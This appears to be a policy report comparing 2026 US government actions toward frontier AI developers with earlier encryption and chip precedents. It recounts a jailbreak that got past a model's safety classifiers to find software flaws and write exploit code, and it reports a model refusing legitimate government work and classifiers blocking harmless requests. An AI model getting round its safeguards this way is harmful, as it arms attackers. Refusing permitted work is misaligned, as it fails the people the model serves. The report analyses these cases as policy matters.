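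In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with a strong, secret method designed by the NSA, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped to create a market for it by buying Clipper telephones and making them easier to export.

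Few customers other than the American government wanted a telephone that the government held a key to, and foreign buyers had even less reason to trust it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the data that identified the chip to investigators. The check protecting that data was only 16 bits long, so about 65,000 attempts would usually be enough. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996. Its purchases were too small a share of the telephone market to set the standard.

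### The Bernstein case and the end of strict controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as an arms exporter would. He sued in 1995, arguing that requiring a licence to publish violated his right to free speech.

In 1996 a federal judge accepted that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment, and found the licensing rules unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case before more judges, but the government relaxed the rules before they reached a decision. The case therefore gives a company that wants to publish model weights less protection than people often suppose. Weights are also less like speech than source code is,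 because nobody can read them to follow an argument.

The government had been easing its controls on encryption while the case went on. In 1996 it dropped a three-year investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet. Late that year it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the more lenient Commerce Department rules, and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail products of any key length to most countries after a single review.

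American officials relaxed export controls on encryption mainly because the controls were hurting American companies without keeping encryption from determined foreigners. Online shopping and banking had created millions of users who needed strong encryption. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. A 1999 survey led by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so a customer who could not buy from an American company could often buy elsewhere.

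Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the global spread of strong encryption, and twenty years of delay may have been valuable to an agency that reads foreign messages. But some internet standards kept the weak "export-grade" option for years after the law stopped requiring it, and researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it. The rule was meant to weaken foreigners' security, but it put Americans at risk too.

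### Influence through buying

Governments can also influence a technology as customers. In the early 1960s the American government was the main buyer of integrated circuits, or chips, which it used in the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo space programme. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild had developed the first chips mostly at their companies' expense, but chips were too expensive for most civilian uses. The economist John Tilton collected the following figures on American production.

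| Year | Total production | Defence and space share | Defence and space purchases | Average price of a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million | $50.00 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $57 million | $8.33 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $115 million | $2.33 |

As the dominant customers for chips, the armed forces could insist on reliability tests and often required a second company to be able to make the same part. These demands affected how companies developed chips, although no law imposed them. Military orders also helped manufacturers gain experience and cut prices, which attracted computer makers and other civilian buyers. Defence and space spending on chips grew almost thirtyfold in six years, but its share of the market fell by nearly two-thirds.

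By 1980 commercial chips were more advanced than many of the chips in American weapons, and the Pentagon began a special programme to catch up. Manufacturers no longer needed to design their main products for the armed forces. A government that wants to influence development through contracts therefore has its best opportunity before the civilian market grows.

### How frontier AI compares

Five features help to explain why control lasted longer in some of these cases than in others.

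| Feature | Atomic energy, 1946 | Encryption, late 1990s | Chips, late 1960s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material | None | None | Advanced chips |
| Secrecy of knowledge | High | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Civilian market | None | Large | Growing fast | Very large |
| Producers | One government | Hundreds of firms | Dozens of firms | A few at the frontier, more close behind |
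| Foreign availability | None | High | Limited | High for slightly older capabilities |

Frontier AI most resembles atomic energy in its need for a scarce input. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, because a state that controls either can limit what others build. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, most of them from Taiwan. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and thousands of ordinary businesses already own them. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

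AI knowledge is partly secret. Developers guard their weights and many of their methods, but Google researchers published the basic design of today's language models in 2017, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an account of how it trained its R1 model.

Civilian customers make up a much larger share of the market for frontier AI than they did for early chips. Even if the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full value of its contract in the first half of 2026, the payment would have been about 1.2 per cent of the company's revenue for those months. In 1968, when the armed forces' influence on the chip industry was already declining, they still bought more than a third of American chips. The Pentagon therefore can't expect to guide the development of frontier AI through ordinary purchases.

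Officials could supervise the few leading American developers more easily than they could the hundreds of firms selling encryption, but foreign developers are close behind. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in the thirteen months to February 2025. Those figures, from Stanford University's AI Index, measure people's preferences between chatbots' answers, which are a poor guide to military value.

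How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what is measured. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average across a broad set of tests. The gap looked wider in the cyber trials of July 2026, where Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models. Even so, limiting access to an American model can deny a capability to rivals only until an open model matches it, unless the government can also slow open developers.

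Vermeer suggests that rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that officials can monitor. He warns against repeating the encryption controls if dangerous AI becomes cheap to make. The same capability may at first exist only in a few companies' data centres, where a government could control it closely, and a year later be in a file that anybody can download.

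### Where the atomic comparison breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is informative. The two technologies are strategically similar in that both may give one country a large military advantage, both need large, visible facilities to develop, and both attract spies.

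The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI models is weakest on copying. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and a second bomb would have needed as much again. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original. A thief who stole a bomb design still needed a factory like Oak Ridge to enrich the uranium, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights does not need to train the model.

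Experts also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will become, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do before Congress debated the 1946 Act. Without a comparable event, legislators would find it harder to justify a born-secret rule for AI research. Such a rule would also affect universities and thousands of ordinary software companies.

The starting point is also different, because corporations are paying for the several "AI Manhattan Projects" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as already under way. To run such a project itself, the government would have to buy out these companies, compel them or compete with them, which it did not need to do in 1946.

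The nuclear licensing system of 1954 is a closer precedent for AI than the government monopoly of 1946, because it let private companies own their plants under government supervision. But the Atomic Energy Commission could enforce its licence terms partly because it owned the fuel. The US government does not own the chips on which frontier models depend, so it would need a new law to require a licence to use them for large training runs.

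## What happened when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military use?

In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, and the Pentagon shut it out of defence work. The dispute tested what the American government can do when a frontier developer refuses its terms. By late November the Pentagon had removed Claude from most or all of its systems, but Anthropic had kept both limits. Courts in California and Washington had reached opposite conclusions about two similar bans.

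### Claude on classified networks

Much of the public evidence comes from court papers, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Pentagon security officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the company won a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

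Anthropic set fewer limits for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. Its usage policy let the military analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these rules and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

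Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The two limits had therefore not kept Claude out of serious military work.

### The two refusals

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March. On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so exempting Anthropic would have contradicted his order.

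Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for a job in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records into profiles that no human staff would have time to compile, and each purchase might still be lawful.

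Anthropic was open to making exceptions to its limits, but this made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably object to having to phone a supplier during an attack.

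### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

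These threats were hard to reconcile, because the government would be treating Anthropic as essential to national security under the DPA and as a danger to it under the designation. Hegseth may have wanted to apply as much pressure as he could, but the contradiction later hurt the government in court.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help.

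Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further than Trump. He said no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the Pentagon. Losing that computing power would have threatened Anthropic's ability to train and run models at all, even for civilians.

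The formal decisions of 3 March were narrower and concerned government purchases. Negotiations had not yet broken down completely, and on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

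### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude risky suppliers. Congress wrote the older one in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies might tamper with the Pentagon's computer equipment. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers more kinds of conduct.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
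| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, plus extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | The court struck down the designation in August | The court upheld the designation 2–1 in September |

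Both laws let the government act quickly. Under section 3252, for example, officials can exclude a supplier without first giving it the usual chance to respond. The defence secretary must instead consult procurement officials and notify Congress. He must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was the first American company to receive such a designation.

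### The California ruling

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from enforcing Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She delayed it for seven days so the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The injunction neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from changing suppliers.

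On 27 August Lin gave her final ruling. Her most important finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for what it said. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

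Lin found direct evidence of the motive in the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memorandum, the main justification for the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company had worked under the same two limits for two years while officials praised Claude and gave it security clearances.

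The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. But its lawyers also said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model even after signing the Pentagon's terms. Lin concluded that signing would not have protected Anthropic from punishment, so its refusal alone could not explain the punishment.

The technical case against Anthropic also weakened. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers could test before use. The government dropped the claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models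 whose inner workings are opaque.

Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a hearing, and that section 3252 did not cover the company's conduct. That law also did not let Hegseth forbid defence contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), Lin made the injunction permanent and refused to give the government even a short delay.

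### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that a later victory could not repair, but gave more weight to the war with Iran. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

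On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as the 2018 law uses the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but said only the older law required such a motive.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for the government. One known refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that training can unintentionally block legitimate government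 work.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously", should mean deliberate subversion or deception. Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor for openly enforcing lawful limits that officials disliked. According to National Law Review, for example, a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills might count as a supply-chain risk, because it could deny the government access.

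The two courts also disagreed about retaliation. Both knew that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke publicly about AI safety. Katsas took this to mean that the dispute was about the contract, since years of similar advocacy had brought no reprisal. Lin thought officials wanted to punish the company in public while quietly making a deal. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts, which contain the clearest evidence of anger at Anthropic's rhetoric, while Katsas was reviewing only the formal exclusion under the 2018 law. That difference explains part of the conflict between the rulings, but Michael's complaint about the press is still hard to reconcile with a purely contractual motive.

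On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. The company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former officials, including former Central Intelligence Agency director Leon Panetta, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

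The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three rulings are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still uphold the ban.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

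The Pentagon still used Anthropic's Claude models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It had until early September to remove them. Hegseth was relying on a supplier that he had called an urgent risk. This suggests either that he considered the immediate danger tolerable or that the military had no replacement ready.

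The Pentagon could break with Anthropic because rival companies were willing to supply it. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to put their AI products on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Some of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so not all of them are equal substitutes for Claude, but the Pentagon no longer depended on one developer's terms.

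OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain similar limits. If so, the department may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's claim to decide what they meant. But in an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". The full contracts would help to show whether the limits are similar, because a promise to obey existing law is weaker than a limit that also rules out some lawful uses.

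The exclusion also affected companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic feared that the full set of bans would cost it at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers.

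Defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they could use it elsewhere. The boundary was often unclear, because a company might use one accounting program with Claude built in for both military and civilian customers. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe, which would extend the ban beyond its wording. The Air Force sent contractors a letter about the exclusion and later reversed it.

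The government treated Claude Mythos Preview differently from Anthropic's other models. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it around April, according to press reports cited in the California case. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model the same month, and in May Michael called it a "separate national security moment". Treating Mythos separately may have been sensible, since it finds flaws in software and has no obvious substitute. But it is hard to explain if officials really believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models.

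In the autumn, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and find targets. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was still using Claude. He made a narrower claim, that it did not use Claude for "war activities" or for anything that Anthropic refused to allow. This did not rule out other uses, perhaps including the NSA's.

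Michael also said in that interview that Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing the commercial terms that bind weapons makers, which would matter to the Pentagon even if its own contract allowed those uses.

### The October Senate bill

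Congress played little part in the dispute, though one proposal would give the Pentagon more information about its AI suppliers. In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules.

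| What the company would report | When |
|---|---|
| National security incidents, such as theft of model weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model | Within 7 days of finding that the problem is serious |
| Confirmation that its earlier information is still correct | At least every 90 days |

Companies would also have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights and training systems, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. Vincent reports that the senators want to use the department's buying power to improve safety before Congress passes broader AI laws.

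The bill would let officials observe AI development but not direct it. It would not settle whether a supplier may limit military use. Because the bill works through contracts, the Pentagon would learn least about the developers it refuses to buy from, which may now include Anthropic. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

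### The arguments of each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that its suppliers are not democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to fund a military programme, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its product, the limits of American military policy would depend on which companies happened to have the best technology. A government that thinks the law on surveillance is too weak should ask Congress to strengthen it.

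The military builds its plans around its equipment and cannot easily replace a model during a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Testing reduces that uncertainty, but no test can cover everything soldiers might ask a model to do. Limits on a contractor's use of Claude can also delay weapons that the Pentagon has ordered from other companies.

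Anthropic can answer that it was selling a product, not trying to command the armed forces. It told the Pentagon which uses it would not support and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's engineers also know more than the Pentagon does about how Claude fails. If a company thinks its product might kill the wrong people when used in a certain way, it has good reason not to sell it for that use, even if the sale would be legal.

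Its legal argument is that the First Amendment protects a contractor's right to criticise government policy, and officials may not try to ruin a contractor for exercising it. The argument applies whether or not the two limits were wise. If officials could retaliate in this way, other suppliers would keep quiet about the dangers of their products, and the Pentagon would lose information it needs.

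Despite the insults of February, the two sides partly agree. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. They disagree mainly over what the government may do after it stops buying. The Pentagon has a strong case for keeping Claude out of weapons whose makers need to use it in ways that Anthropic forbids, but a much weaker case for barring contractors from using it in unrelated civilian work.

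### Which instruments worked

Officials used or threatened several instruments within a few days, with very different results.

| Instrument | What officials did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying power | Cancelled the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic | The contracts had ended |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Barred Claude from Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work | In force while Anthropic sought a rehearing |
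| Designation under section 3252 | Made a second, parallel exclusion | The California court had struck it down |
| Ban across the federal government | Told every agency to stop using Claude | The California court had struck it down |
| Ban on all dealings with defence contractors | Announced on social media | The California court had struck it down |
| DPA order | Threatened Anthropic with one | Officials had not used it |

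The Pentagon used its buying power and exclusion to get rid of a supplier. Its agreements with other companies mattered just as much, because without them it would have had to choose between Anthropic's terms and older or weaker tools. If only one developer had offered a suitable model, Hegseth would have had a stronger motive to try the DPA.

None of these measures got the Pentagon what it originally wanted, which was Claude without the two limits. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. The threats against its other customers and suppliers might have forced it to give in, but they went beyond what the law allowed or never took effect. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might well have accepted the same ultimatum.

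The dispute partly supports the idea that defence needs lead to new government powers. Officials did not accept Anthropic's refusal, and one appeals court interpreted an existing law broadly in their favour. But they also managed without Anthropic for most military work and got the terms they wanted from other companies through ordinary purchasing. The Pentagon gained more control over which models its contractors use, while Anthropic could still decide what it sells and to whom.

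The September ruling could still influence development. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulation", a developer that wants defence customers has a reason to train its models differently or build a separate version for the government. Larger developers can afford a separate version, as Claude Gov shows. The Pentagon would then shape the model it buys, while the public version could keep its limits.

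## How do security agencies influence which models are released?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to a few organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed on 9 June. Within three days, a US government order led Anthropic to take the public version offline worldwide.

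Officials were worried about who outside the military could use this public version. The order had nothing to do with how soldiers might use it, and the Pentagon had not bought it.

### Why release became a security question

A public release gives everyone who opens an account the same hacking capabilities. Defenders have to find each flaw in their systems and then write, test and install a patch, which can take a rural hospital or small bank weeks, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. A month's head start therefore helps defenders even if everyone eventually gets the model.

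The NSA has another use for early access, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that advance knowledge of a model could help with offensive and defensive cyber operations. But an agency that learns of a flaw may be tempted to exploit it instead of getting it fixed. In 2017 somebody published a stolen NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

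### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump almost signed a very similar order in May. The White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted the government's early access cut from the draft's 90 days to 14.

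The text published by the White House sets out this process:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber skills and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.

2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting officials who include the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

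3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the company's secrets.

4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which might include power companies or banks.

If a developer offered a covered model to the government on 1 September, officials could test it until 1 October, and trusted partners would then receive it. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start lasts, so the public might wait several more weeks. But the developer could lose very little time by giving officials access while it was still finishing its safeguards.

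Section 3(c) of the order expressly withholds authority for compulsory licences. In *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, the lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026) think this clause was a response to fears that government review would become an approval process in practice. However, the clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

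The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks it significant that an intelligence agency makes the decision instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on them. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand their models to an American spy agency.

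### A secret framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary scheme. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was ready and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the test measures or the starting date. The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

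Semafor reports that the government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. It also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper ones. Without the document, outsiders can't check either point or learn whether any developer has refused to take part.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing dangerous models before release is reasonable, but objects that officials are relying on discretion instead of published rules. She suggests a public threshold for AI, similar to past export rules for encryption, which stated key lengths openly while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers also attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

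Semafor defends the secrecy by arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is no finished method to hide. It says the main benefit is that the government learns early what is coming. This is a fair reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and foreign spies could learn from them, but a poor reason to hide deadlines or how officials choose the partners who get a valuable product before their competitors.

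### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that might help a hacker. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

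No developer can make such safeguards perfect. A jailbreak is a technique that gets round them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The American and British governments had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

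| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders it to suspend access by foreign nationals, and it disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

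The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It covered foreign nationals abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans too, though its older models stayed available.

Officials acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder. The researchers had found prompts that made Fable identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended.

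Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the directive could not have stopped them from using Kimi. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and it tested only the tasks in Amazon's report.

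### How export law applied to a chatbot

The Commerce Department administers most controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, usually by requiring a licence. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. It did this to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022, before imposing wider limits on AI chips for China.

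The law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". For example, a company that needs a licence to send a chip design to India would normally also need one to show the design to an Indian engineer working in its California office on a temporary visa. The ordinary rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, but Anthropic mentions no such exemption in its account of the directive.

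Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm notes that many people use a model without logging in to it. For example, if an American company's programming tool automatically sends work to the newest Claude model, a foreign contractor using the tool could put the company in breach.

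It is unclear whether the law covers this kind of access. Fable's users receive answers, while the weights stay in a data centre. The Commerce Department has generally distinguished sending software to a customer from letting the customer run it on a remote server. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could argue that some answers, such as working exploit code, are controlled technology. Anthropic obeyed, and the controls ended before a court could settle the question.

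A developer that disobeyed such a directive in order to test it in court would take a serious risk, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of government agencies, although a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. Anthropic had more legal options when it challenged its exclusion from Pentagon work.

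### Reasons, objections and gaps

Officials told Anthropic that they were concerned about the jailbreak, but their letter gave no details. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymously sourced reports that officials feared a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's abilities, but it treats this motive as unconfirmed.

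The best argument for the directive is that officials could not immediately tell how far the jailbreak reached. They could restore access after a mistaken shutdown, but could not recover stolen data or undo an attack on a hospital. Anthropic had also publicly warned that the underlying model was dangerous. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

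Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a fair and open process based on technical evidence. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence before it had to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

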